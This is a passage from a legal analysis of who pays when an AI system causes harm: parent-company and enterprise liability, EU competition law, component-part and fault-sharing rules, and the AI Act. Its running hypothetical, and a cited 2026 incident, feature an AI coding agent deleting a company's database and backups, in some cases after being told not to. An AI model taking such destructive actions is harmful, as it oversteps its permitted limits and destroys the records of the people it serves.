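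The court found BHP at fault for its own conduct, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court rules that BHP is liable for the collapse of the Fundão Dam* (2025), written by a barrister who acted for the claimants. BHP controlled Samarco, took responsibility for assessing and managing the dam's risks, and took part in its operation. Together, those facts gave BHP a duty to avoid careless harm. By August 2014 BHP knew or should have known that the dam had serious structural problems, yet Samarco kept building it higher. The finding of strict liability had a broader basis, because Brazilian courts also consider who financed a polluting activity and who profited from it.

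Much of the evidence was mundane. BHP people sat on committees and subcommittees of Samarco's board, which led the judge to describe BHP as "involved in the activities of Samarco at every level". Kennedys' *Implications of the recent Municipio De Mariana v BHP Group High Court ruling* mentions monthly spreadsheets in which a BHP team set Samarco deadlines on costs, cash flow, production, projects, risk and critical incidents. An American court applying *Bestfoods* would probably treat the entries on costs and cash flow as ordinary oversight and focus on those about risk and incidents.

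The Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal on 6 May 2026. According to the Solicitors Journal's *Município de Mariana v BHP* (2026), the only point to go forward concerned interest on the claimants' legal costs, with a hearing provisionally set for October. The damages trial will start in April 2027 with 40 lead claimants, according to Serle Court's *Permission to appeal refused in landmark Brazilian dam litigation* (2026). The claimants will therefore receive any damages more than eleven years after the collapse.

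Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much the judgment matters outside Brazil. Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* emphasises that the judgment applies Brazilian law to Brazilian facts. Brick Court Chambers accept this but think the reasoning shows how an English judge might approach a claim like *Vedanta*. Their view seems right for the finding of fault, which was based on control, assumed responsibility and participation, but English negligence law has nothing like the strict liability that Brazil imposes on indirect polluters.

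### Involvement in an AI group

A parent company in an AI group can take part in a subsidiary's work by setting its safety policy, approving its releases, allocating its computing power or controlling its model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. No court has yet applied these cases to an AI developer's parent, so the table is an estimate of when a parent would be liable.

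| Decision | Probably ordinary oversight | Evidence that the parent ran the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Parent publishes general principles for the group | Parent writes the test for destructive actions and checks that the developer applies it |
| Release | Parent's board hears about a planned launch | Parent's own committee decides whether the model ships |
| Weights | Parent owns the intellectual property | Parent's staff decide who may use the model and when to withdraw it |
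| Computing power | Parent sets a yearly budget | Parent orders the developer to move computers from safety tests to a product launch |

English courts would hold a parent company responsible for safety policy more readily than courts would under *Bestfoods*, because a flawed group-wide policy can make the parent liable if the subsidiary simply follows it.

Release decisions would probably give the customer its best evidence. Suppose the developer's testers report that the model sometimes deletes backups, and a committee of the parent's employees orders the launch anyway. If the committee members hold no post at the developer, they are in the same position as Williams. If they are also the developer's directors, an American court would start by presuming that they acted for the developer. The customer would then need evidence that they put the parent's interests first, perhaps an email saying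 that the launch would damage the developer but had to happen before the parent announced its results.

Control of the weights is weaker evidence by itself. It shows that the parent could have stopped the model, but under *Vedanta* the power to intervene creates no duty to use it. The evidence is stronger if the parent regularly withdrew unsafe models and left this one running. Allocating computing power resembles allocating money, so *Forsythe* is the closest case. Giving the subsidiary little computing power for safety work would not make the parent liable, but ordering it to cancel a particular test might.

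The parent must also have been involved in the activity that caused the harm. A parent might run every test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but leave the model's handling of databases entirely to the developer. If the model then deleted a customer's records, the parent's weapons testing would do little to help the customer hold the parent liable.

### One business in several companies

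The customer might have no evidence that the parent took part in the decisions that led to the deletion. Enterprise liability could still help, because it depends on whether the companies operate as one business. John Walkovszky made this kind of claim when he alleged that Carlton's ten cab companies were parts of a single taxi business.

Adolf Berle made the classic argument for treating a corporate group as one business in *The Theory of Enterprise Entity* (1947). The state grants a company legal personality so that a real business can operate through it. If the owners then split one business among several companies, the legal units no longer match the business, and Berle thought a court could treat the business itself as the unit. He wrote, "Whenever 'corporate entity' is challenged, the court looks at the enterprise," a line quoted in Pargendler's *The New Corporate Law of Corporate Groups*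 (2024). This was too confident as a description of what courts do, since Pargendler finds continued resistance to setting aside limited liability within groups, and no clear trend.

California has come closest to adopting Berle's idea. In *Las Palmas Associates v. Las Palmas Center Associates* (1991), a dispute over the sale of a shopping centre, a state appeal court relied on it to explain how one company can owe an affiliate's debts. Under this "single-enterprise" rule, the claimant must prove unity and injustice, as in ordinary veil-piercing, but the unity is among the companies in the group.

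A claimant can use the rule even after winning a case. In *Toho-Towa v. Morgan Creek Productions* (2013), a Japanese film distributor had won an arbitration award against one company in the Morgan Creek group. The appeal court let the distributor add another Morgan Creek company to the judgment because there was evidence that the group had operated as a single business. A Californian customer could win against an AI developer first and then ask the court to add the parent or a wealthy affiliate to the judgment. The customer would generally have to show that the added company had controlled the defence of the original case.

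The Texas Supreme Court rejected this form of liability in *SSP Partners v. Gladstrong Investments* (2008). After a child died in a fire started with a disposable lighter, the retailer that sold it tried to make an American company answer for its Hong Kong affiliate. Lower courts had been treating companies as one enterprise based on factors such as a shared name, shared offices, common employees and centralised accounting. The Supreme Court held that such factors do not show abuse. Businesses may lawfully set up affiliated companies to limit their liability while pursuing common goals, so a claimant must prove that someone used the corporate form to commit fraud, evade an obligation or do some similar wrong.

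The two states are closer than this makes them sound, since California also requires injustice, but they differ in what counts as injustice. Suppose the developer has no employees. The parent's engineers train the model on the parent's computers without a contract, and customers pay their licence fees into the parent's account. A Californian judge might well find it unjust for the parent to keep the fees and leave a customer's claim unpaid. In Texas the customer would have to prove something worse, such as that the parent had stripped the developer of its assets to avoid a claim it knew was coming.

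Computing power matters more here than for direct liability. If the developer rents time on the group's computers at market prices and keeps the invoices, the arrangement looks like trade between separate companies. Free, unrecorded use suggests a single business. Many American courts apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated, so a group that plans ahead can avoid California's rule.

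### The European undertaking

EU competition law goes much further than either state. Its bans on cartels and on abuse of market power apply to an "undertaking", meaning an economic unit that may contain several companies. The European Commission, which enforces the bans, can therefore fine a parent for what its subsidiary did.

In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), Akzo subsidiaries had taken part in a cartel for choline chloride, an animal-feed additive, and the European Commission had fined the parent as well. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that when a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the Commission may presume that the parent had decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct in the market. The parent can try to prove that the subsidiary acted independently, but parents rarely succeed. The shareholding decided *Akzo*, so the Commission did not need to find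 an employee like Williams.

In *Skanska* (2019), the Court of Justice held that "undertaking" has the same meaning in victims' damages claims as in decisions on fines. The Finnish city of Vantaa had sought damages for the inflated prices it paid to an asphalt cartel. The owners of several cartel members had dissolved those companies and carried on their businesses. The Court therefore held that the companies now running the businesses were liable for the damage.

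*Sumal* (2021) extended liability from parents down to subsidiaries. The Commission had found that Daimler took part in a cartel of truck makers. Sumal, a Spanish firm, had bought trucks through Daimler's Spanish subsidiary and sued that subsidiary, which the Commission had not accused of anything. The Court of Justice held that a subsidiary can be liable for its parent's infringement if economic, organisational and legal ties make them one unit and the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the infringement. Selling the products that the cartel covered is one such link. A group that sells both trucks and insurance would therefore not expose its insurance company to claims over truck prices.

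Deleting a customer's records does not breach competition law, so the customer in the hypothetical case could not use this doctrine. If a legislature adopted the same doctrine for harm caused by AI, the customer would need to prove only that the developer was liable and that the parent owned all of the developer's shares. Under a rule like *Sumal*, a customer could also sue the group's local sales company for a decision its parent made abroad.

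A group could still avoid the presumption by sharing ownership of the subsidiary, because the presumption applies only to a parent that holds all or nearly all of the shares. It would not have covered BHP, which owned half of Samarco. If the developer's parent sold a fifth of the shares to outside investors, the customer would again have to prove actual influence, using the same kinds of documents that direct liability requires.

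### Shielding assets and splitting duties

Pargendler distinguishes two ways the law separates companies in a group, which arguments about whether the group is one enterprise often confuse. "Asset partitioning" separates the companies' property, so that one company's creditors can't take another's money. "Regulatory partitioning" separates their legal rights and duties other than responsibility for debts. A legislature or court can remove either and leave the other in place.

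Her main evidence is how the law treats a parent company's shareholders. The hundred largest American public companies reported an average of 204 major subsidiaries each in 2020. If the law treated each subsidiary as entirely separate from its parent, the parent's shareholders would have little say over most of the business. Many jurisdictions now let them inspect a subsidiary's records, sue its directors or vote on the sale of its main assets without first proving abuse. In 2000 only one American state allowed such inspections and only seven allowed such votes, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's version of *The New Corporate Law of Corporate Groups*. By 2020 the number of states with similar statutes had more than quadrupled.

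Countries that relax one kind of separation do not necessarily relax the other. The UK has been a leader in extending shareholders' rights to subsidiaries but seldom makes shareholders pay a company's debts. Brazil has aggressively weakened limited liability within groups but has been slower to extend shareholders' rights.

Pargendler also gives an economic reason for treating creditors and shareholders differently. A bank that lends to a group's hotel subsidiary can study the hotels and ignore the oil business, which makes the loan easier to assess. Shareholders in the parent gain or lose from both businesses, so separating the two saves them no effort. She acknowledges that the argument about lenders is weaker in practice, because companies in a group often guarantee each other's debts. The argument also has little to do with strangers whom a subsidiary injures.

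If an AI safety statute counted affiliates' revenue when deciding which firms had to comply, it would remove only the regulatory partition. In the invented case, the parent's size might then oblige the developer to publish a safety plan, but the customer could still collect only $1m. The European concept of an undertaking removes both partitions, because the same economic unit has the duty and owes the fine or damages. Courts often justify protecting parents from liability by saying that subsidiaries are autonomous. Pargendler thinks that premise is hard to maintain when the law already gives the parent's directors and shareholders so much control over subsidiaries.

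### Parents that look away

If parent companies can be held liable because they were involved in their subsidiaries' safety work, they have a reason to stay out of it. Brick Court Chambers call it a paradox that centralised governance may make accidents less likely but also lead to more lawsuits, because it creates documents that prove the parent's control.

Suppose the developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing the $40m loss. A safety review by the parent would cost $100,000 a year and reduce the chance to 0.1%. Assume that the developer has $1m and no insurance, that no other firm would have to pay, and that courts make no mistakes. The table gives the group's yearly cost, which is the price of the review plus the damages it expects to pay.

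| Rule | Parent stays out | Parent runs the review |
|---|---|---|
| Involved parents are strictly liable | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| Involved parents are liable only if careless | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Parents are strictly liable for any subsidiary they own | $400,000 | $140,000 |

The review would prevent $360,000 of expected harm a year, but under either rule that bases liability on involvement, the group saves money by skipping it. A negligence rule reduces the incentive to skip it but doesn't remove it. The review is worth buying for the group only if liability is based on ownership.

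Some evidence suggests that parents respond to such incentives. Before 1998, some appeals courts had held parents liable for closely controlling a subsidiary's business. The Supreme Court ended this with a narrower test in *Bestfoods*, and Akey and Appel found higher toxic emissions after the decision. Their result supports the claim that protecting parents weakens precautions, although they did not observe whether parents had withdrawn from safety decisions.

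Leaving safety to a subsidiary can also hurt the parent's business. A holding company with dozens of unrelated businesses can easily leave safety to each of them, but a parent whose future depends on one AI model is unlikely to give up control over its release to save $130,000 a year. It is more likely to keep making the decisions and change the formal arrangements, for instance by appointing its executives to the developer's board so that they appear to be acting for the developer.

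Existing law already penalises some failures to supervise a subsidiary. Under *Vedanta*, a parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiaries but doesn't may owe a duty to their victims. The parent can avoid that duty by saying less in public, but outsiders would then know less about its safety practices. The parent's shareholders may also be able to sue its directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), as Pargendler recounts, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed investors to sue a food company's directors over a listeria outbreak, even though the business belonged to a partnership in which the company held 69%. But damages in such a suit normally go to the company, so the people who fell ill get nothing from it.

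Some reformers would keep the focus on involvement but define it more broadly. *The duty to prevent corporate harms* (2026) argues that outsiders should be liable to the extent that they actually control the relevant activity, and asks courts to interpret "creating a source of danger" and "assumption of responsibility" generously. On that reading, a parent that set up a thinly funded developer to build a risky model and then kept its distance might have created a source of danger. But the parent would escape liability if a court also required actual control.

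Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong without any fault of its own, as an employer does for an employee. It would remove a parent company's advantage in staying out of its subsidiary's affairs, because the parent would be liable even if it avoided meetings and left safety reports unread. *Solving the “parent company problem”* (Giliker, 2026) examines whether parents should be vicariously liable or liable only for their own negligence.

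Any rule that makes parents pay because they own a subsidiary gives them a reason to own less. The parent in the invented case could sell the developer and buy the model under a contract, or leave the riskiest work to start-ups with no parent at all. Customers would then be worse off, unless they could show that another firm in the supply chain was also at fault.

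## How is liability shared between a developer, a fine-tuner, a host and an operator?

The developer, the fine-tuner, the host and the operator in the invented case are independent firms, so there is no corporate veil between them to pierce. A customer who wants damages from the host must show that the host is itself liable.

In *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loss at a real company in 2026, when a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted the company's entire database and all its backups. They name three firms that might be responsible: the AI company, the maker of the coding tool and the company that gave the agent access. They argue that India's Consumer Protection Act probably covers all three but has no rule for dividing the loss. American and English courts have developed such rules, mostly in cases about machines,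 shops and restaurants.

### The developer as a supplier of parts

A developer whose model is built into someone else's agent is in much the same position as a firm that sells engines to a generator maker. American courts usually protect suppliers of sound parts from liability. Under the California Supreme Court's rule, included in the state's standard jury instructions as *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a supplier is liable for injuries from the finished product only if the part was itself defective and injured someone, or if the supplier helped integrate the part into the product and the integration created the defect that caused the harm.

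Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which many states follow, requires the supplier's participation to be "substantial". The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the section in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001) and relied on an official comment under which neither building a part to the buyer's specifications nor giving technical advice about it counts as substantial participation. A supplier of a sound part also has no general duty to warn about the dangers of the finished product, as The Florida Bar explains.

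The customer would therefore try to show that the model was defective before anyone built an agent on it. A defect is hard to show if the model deleted files because it was instructed to, since deleting files is normal in database work. It is much easier to show if the model deleted the backups after being told to leave them alone. A missing warning can also make a part defective. If the developer's tests had shown that the model sometimes deletes backups, and the developer told none of its licensees, the customer would have a claim even if the model was otherwise sound.

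Selling standard access to a model is unlikely to count as substantial participation. The position changes if the developer's engineers spent months with the fine-tuner, choosing training examples and deciding when the agent should ask for approval. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge let a claim of this kind proceed against Google, which had allegedly supplied a chatbot company with both technology and infrastructure, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI chatbot a product?*

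The rule favours developers of general-purpose models over firms that build a system for one task. Wang and colleagues note that the developer and deployer of a task-specific system often create it together, so both can foresee what might go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual harm. English lawyers expect a similar pattern. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, issued a statement on AI liability in July 2026 that Whittaker calls authoritative in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI*, the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability than careless users or makers of narrow applications.

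*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on cases about component parts to propose factors for courts to weigh, including each firm's expertise, its role in the harm, what it should have foreseen and the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient. In the invented case, these factors point to different firms, because the developer knows most about the model but the operator could have added an approval step in an afternoon. The older cases may not settle such conflicts, because decisions on parts and raw materials often look confused and contradictory (Fischer, 2002).

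### When the fine-tuner changes the model

A manufacturer can often escape liability if somebody substantially altered its product after the sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastics factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine to suit its production process, and a worker's hand went through the hole. The New York Court of Appeals held that the machine's maker was not liable for the design, despite evidence that it had known about such alterations. The same court qualified this in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), where a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder and a teenage employee lost his hand. It held that a manufacturer that can foresee the removal of a safety device may still have a duty to warn users about the danger.

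A fine-tuner that trained away the model's habit of asking before it deletes anything resembles the plastics factory. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) similarly argues that when someone downstream strips a model's guardrails, the developer's liability should fall and that of deployers or users should rise. But if the developer sold fine-tuning as a service and knew that it often weakens this habit, *Liriano* suggests that the developer should have told its customers.

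A fault introduced by fine-tuning can be harder to see than the hole in the gate. A fine-tuner might train the model on thousands of database tasks, none of which involves asking for permission, and never notice that the model has stopped asking. Experts could test for this by giving the same tasks to the versions from before and after fine-tuning, if both still exist.

Zhang argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law is wrong to treat fine-tuning as ordinary use, because it changes how a model behaves and what risks it carries. On this view, a fine-tuner is more like a manufacturer, which is how EU law already treats a firm that substantially modifies a product. This argument could leave the customer worse off if it cleared the developer, because the customer would gain a stronger claim against the fine-tuner, which has $3m, but lose a possible route to the parent's $5bn.

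### Brands and control

Under the apparent-manufacturer rule, a firm that sells another's product as its own, such as a shop that puts its brand on a kettle from an unnamed factory, is liable as if it were the manufacturer. A host that sold access to the developer's model under the host's brand could be liable in the same way, although a label naming the developer would weaken the claim. The rule is valuable to victims in states that otherwise protect sellers who did not make the product. Some of those states also withdraw the protection when the manufacturer is insolvent, which might help a customer facing a developer with only $1m. The rule fits the operator poorly, because the operator sold a record-keeping service, not the agent.

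Under agency law, a firm that controls others' work in detail can be liable for their negligence even if they are not its employees, but it is usually not liable for the negligence of independent contractors. The AI agent does not count as an employee. Petrin explains that existing law allows only humans and legal entities to be legal agents, though a program can be an instrument through which someone acts. The customer would have to show that one of the four firms was acting as the agent of another, much as the job applicant in *Mobley v. Workday* argued that a software vendor was the agent of the employers using its hiring tools.

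Franchise cases are a useful guide because a franchisor sets many rules for a business it does not own. In *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen* (2004), a prisoner on work release walked out of his job at a franchised Arby's restaurant and shot two people. The plaintiffs argued that Arby's was responsible for the franchisee's poor supervision of him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a franchisor is liable for its franchisee's negligence only if it controls, or has a right to control, the daily operation of the specific part of the business that allegedly caused the harm. Arby's did not control supervision of the restaurant's staff.

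A developer that publishes a usage policy and can close accounts has about as much control over an operator as Arby's had over the restaurant. A host would be more likely to be liable if it ran the operator's agents as a managed service and decided each day which files they could delete. As in *Bestfoods*, control matters only if it concerns the activity that caused the harm, so firms again have a reason to stay out of safety decisions.

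### A customer the host should have cut off

Someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be drunk may have to pay the people the driver hits. American law applies the same principle to anyone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The danger can come from inexperience as well as malice. The principle fits a host particularly well because a host provides ongoing access to the model, rather than handing it over once, and can withdraw that access.

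Suppose three other businesses had told the host that this operator's agents were deleting backups, and the host had sent each of them an automated reply. The customer would then have a serious negligence claim against the host. Without such complaints, the host could say that it served thousands of operators and had no reason to single this one out.

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes a broader duty to take reasonable care against causing harm, including by enabling someone else's crime. Courts sometimes make exceptions for criminal misuse, but often refuse when a dangerous thing was stolen from the defendant and the harm was severe and highly foreseeable. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* reports that the UK taskforce is more cautious, and thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse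 unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the firm should have prevented the misuse.

Liability could depend on the host's records. Ramakrishnan observes that an API can log how people use a model, but when anyone can download a model's weights, victims will often struggle to prove that an attacker used that model. He worries that this gives developers a reason to prefer open-weight release, the riskier kind.

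### Whether a hosted model is a product

Strict product liability extends to every business in the chain of distribution, so it could apply even to a careful host that had no warning of the problem. But it would do so only if the model counts as a product and the host as one of its distributors.

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a federal judge in California who treated some features of social media platforms as products in 2023. Also in 2023, a California state judge held that the platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them to continue. The judge in *Garcia* treated the chatbot as a product.

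Hosting makes the question harder because it looks like a service. The model stays on the host's computers, and the operator receives only its outputs. However, California's courts have been willing to extend strict liability to businesses that neither made nor designed the product. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a case about a hoverboard that was bought on Amazon's website and caught fire, the appeal court considered whether Amazon could help make products safe or put pressure on the manufacturer, whether it might be the only business the victim could reach, and whether it could spread the cost of compensation. These factors all favour holding a large AI host liable. The host can refuse untested models and raise its prices slightly to cover claims, and in the invented case it is the only one of the four firms with enough money to pay them.

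Ramakrishnan objects to relying on product liability mainly because it covers both too much and too little. If everyone who passes on a defective model is liable, a hobbyist who builds a small app on a free model could owe damages for a flaw he had no way of finding. Yet if a developer stores its model carelessly and a thief uses it to kill people, product liability does not apply, because nobody sold or distributed anything. It also doesn't cover harm from models that a company uses only internally. Negligence covers all of these cases, so he would keep it as the main basis for AI liability.

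A legislature could remove the doubt about hosts by naming them in the statute. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, defines a "distributor" of a frontier model to include firms that host it, fine-tune it for resale or provide an API. India's consumer statute avoids much of the problem by applying product liability to service providers as well as manufacturers and sellers. However, Kumar and colleagues note that it excludes free services.

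### What the firms can settle by contract

The four firms usually agree in advance who pays if something goes wrong. In an indemnity, one firm promises to reimburse another for certain losses. A liability cap limits how much one firm can recover from the other. A developer might also exclude liability for how a customer deploys its model and make that customer responsible for testing and oversight. The UK taskforce expects such terms to remain the most important legal framework for AI liability in practice, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026).

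These terms don't bind the victim, because a contract generally cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. If the developer's contract capped its liability to the fine-tuner at $100,000, the customer could still sue the developer for millions. If the operator had promised to indemnify the host, the customer could still sue the host. The host would then have to ask the operator for reimbursement, but the operator has only $0.5m, so the promise would be almost worthless.

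However, if the customer's own contract with the operator capped damages at $50,000, the customer might be unable to collect even the operator's $0.5m. Some contracts extend such a cap to the operator's suppliers, so a customer who signed one could lose much of its claim against the host too.

Contracts between the firms can also affect the customer indirectly, by influencing what a court thinks each firm should have done. A developer whose contracts required testing before deployment can argue that it reasonably expected someone to test. That argument is much weaker if the developer knew that its smaller customers never tested.

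Legislators sometimes restrict how firms can divide liability by contract. The Colorado General Assembly has voided most terms that would shift the cost of a developer's or deployer's own discrimination onto the other, for claims over automated decisions made from January 2027 onward. Developers and deployers can still insure against the cost of their own discrimination.

### Dividing the $40m

Suppose the customer wins against all four firms, and the jury assigns 30% of the fault each to the developer, the fine-tuner and the operator, and 10% to the host. How much the customer receives then depends on whether liability is several or joint and several.

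Under several liability, each firm owes only its own share. The developer, fine-tuner and operator each owe $12m, and the host owes $4m. The fine-tuner can pay only $3m and the operator only $0.5m. If the customer can collect from the developer's parent, it receives $19.5m in total. Otherwise, the developer pays only $1m and the total falls to $8.5m.

Under joint and several liability, each firm owes the customer the whole $40m, and a firm that pays more than its share can claim contribution from the others. The table shows who finally bears the loss if nobody has insurance and the firms able to pay divide any uncollectible amount in proportion to their fault.

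| Who bears the loss | Several, parent reached | Several, parent out of reach | Joint and several, parent reached | Joint and several, parent out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and parent | $12m | $1m | $27.4m | $1m |
| Fine-tuner | $3m | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| Host | $4m | $4m | $9.1m | $35.5m |
| Operator | $0.5m | $0.5m | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Customer | $20.5m | $31.5m | $0 | $0 |

If the parent can't be made to pay, the host bears almost nine-tenths of the loss, though it was only a tenth at fault. That seems harsh, but someone has to bear the shares of the firms that can't pay, and in this example the only alternative is a customer who was not at fault.

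Under joint and several liability, a great deal also depends on whether the jury finds the host at fault at all. If the jury had put the host's share at zero, the customer would have collected at most $4.5m without the parent, whereas a share of 1% would have let the customer collect everything. Both sides would therefore spend heavily on arguing whether the host was at fault, and the host might settle for a large sum even if the evidence against it was weak.

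Many American states have adopted a compromise in which a defendant owes the whole loss only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, commonly 50% or 51%. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes several such rules. None of the four firms would reach the threshold, so the customer would collect the same $19.5m or $8.5m as under several liability. A single company that had both trained and fine-tuned the model would have 60% of the fault and owe the whole loss. Dividing the work between independent firms can therefore protect each of them, even if they divided it for reasons unrelated to liability.

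Agency law can partly undo this. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, which took the employer past the state's 60% threshold. If the fine-tuner had been the developer's agent, a court could add their shares in the same way.

Other states redistribute the share of a party that cannot pay, and a victim who was partly at fault may have to bear some of it. In the California case *Ambriz v. Kress*, an injured driver was 20% at fault and a solvent defendant 10%, so the driver bore two-thirds of what an insolvent defendant could not pay. Suppose the jury in the invented case had moved 10% of the fault from the operator to the customer because the customer kept no copies of its own. If the parent could not be made to pay, the host and the customer would each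 bear $17.75m.

### How reliable the shares are

These calculations treat the fault percentages as known. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* notes that each company's contribution is hard to prove when one supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. It points to American hazardous-waste clean-up law as a possible template, which puts the burden of proof on the firms involved. That would help the customer, who has the least access to the evidence.

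The customer must also show that each firm's carelessness made a difference. If the developer skipped a test, for example, the customer must show that running it would have prevented the deletion. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued that this will be very hard to prove because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have often relaxed the requirement when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In cases about missing warnings, for instance, some courts presume that the victim would have followed a proper warning.

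To study how ordinary people assign fault, Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American participants two of four stories each and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the firm deploying the AI, its user and the AI system itself. In one story, an AI deleted business data after the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups. About 36% of participants put some blame on the AI in at least one story.

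The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user rather than the deployer. Much of this could have happened because raising every remaining share in proportion also raises the victim's. But in 26 of the 95 responses where the researchers could adjust for this, the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them.

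Nguyen and colleagues also taught some participants about rules such as joint and several liability, to see whether they would change their findings to help the victim get paid. Only 10 of 258 responses crossed a relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. On this basis they propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. The result is somewhat reassuring for a host worried that jurors would invent 1% of fault so that the victim could collect from it. The evidence is far from conclusive, because participants answered an online survey alone, without hearing lawyers or deliberating, and the study did not separate developers from deployers. The proposal would also not help victims when jurors shift the AI's blame onto them. In the data-loss story, participants on average put 41% of the fault on the victim once the AI was excluded.

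### Who gains when a group splits itself up

In the table, keeping the developer in a thinly funded subsidiary saves its group $11m under several liability, and the customer loses the same amount. Under joint and several liability, the group saves about $26.4m, and the host loses that amount. Joint and several liability therefore protects the customer, but the group still has a reason to keep the developer in a thinly funded subsidiary.

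The host can try to recover the money through a contribution claim, but it faces the same obstacle as the customer. It can easily collect the developer's $1m, but to collect from the parent it must pierce the corporate veil or prove that the parent is directly liable. The same problem arises in English law. In an example that Mills & Reeve take from the UK taskforce's statement, an NHS trust remains liable to a patient for harm from a supplier's defective AI tool but may seek contribution from the developer. The trust can recover from the developer only what the developer can pay.

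Still, the host is a tougher opponent for the parent than the customer would be. It can afford a long lawsuit, and it may have years of emails with the parent's staff about the model. More importantly, unlike the customer, it can protect itself before anything goes wrong by refusing to offer the model unless the parent guarantees the developer's debts.

The liability rule determines whether the host has any reason to ask for the guarantee. If the $40m loss has a 1% chance of occurring each year, the host's expected cost under joint and several liability is $355,000 a year without the guarantee and about $91,000 with it. Under several liability, the expected cost is $40,000 a year with or without the guarantee, so the guarantee is worth nothing to the host.

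A developer whose model every host needs may be able to refuse such a demand. The host could also do what the parent did and move its own riskier business into a subsidiary holding $1m. The customer would then collect $5.5m from the whole chain, even under joint and several liability.

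## What do AI and product liability laws already say about the chain?

Courts developed the rules on component parts, shared fault and corporate groups for older industries. Legislators in the EU and several American states have since written laws specifically for AI. Most of these laws impose duties on companies before any harm occurs, and only public authorities can enforce them. The broadest new right for victims to sue for compensation is in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software released after 8 December 2026.

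### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns firms duties by role. A developer that markets a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, is the "provider" of that model. A firm that builds an AI system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name is the provider of that system. The operator is usually a "deployer". Hosts have no category of their own, so their duties depend on whether they also act as providers or deployers, or distribute someone else's system.

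The developer must document its model and tell the firms that build on it what the model can and cannot do. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then also test for those risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A provider has heavy duties only if its system is "high-risk", a category that includes tools for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The provider of such a system must manage the risks, make human oversight possible, build in automatic logging and check that the system complies before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

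Reorganising a company's records is not on the high-risk list, so in the invented case nearly all of the Act's duties would fall on the developer. The Act would not require the operator to keep logs or approve deletions.

The rules on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Legislators have postponed them to late 2027 or 2028, according to the think tank CERRE's report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). But supervision of general-purpose models has begun. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information from developers and fine them since 2 August 2026.

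The AI Act gives victims no claim for damages, and the fines go to public budgets. It may still reduce what a group gains by keeping a developer small. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15m or 3% of an "undertaking's" worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In *ILVA* (2025), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice calculated the maximum fine using the competition-law meaning of "undertaking", which can cover a whole corporate group. If the court reads the AI Act the same way, the parent's turnover will count towards the maximum.

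### When a later firm becomes the provider

A firm further down the chain can take over the provider's duties. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, this happens in three situations:

- the firm puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

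Suppose the operator in the invented case uses its record-keeping agent to rank job applicants. The agent is now a hiring tool, so the operator becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The firm that first marketed the agent stops being the provider of that particular system.

The original firm must help its successor. The amended text specifies that it must provide adequate technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. This addresses the gap in knowledge that Reed and colleagues described. But the original firm doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which any developer can do in its terms of use.

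A separate paragraph narrows the gap by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the firm that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. The operator could therefore still insist on an agreement with the developer, though it would have little bargaining power if it had already broken the terms of use.

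Article 25 reassigns duties owed to regulators but does not change liability to victims, so a developer that is no longer the provider can still owe damages under national law.

### The one-third threshold for fine-tuners

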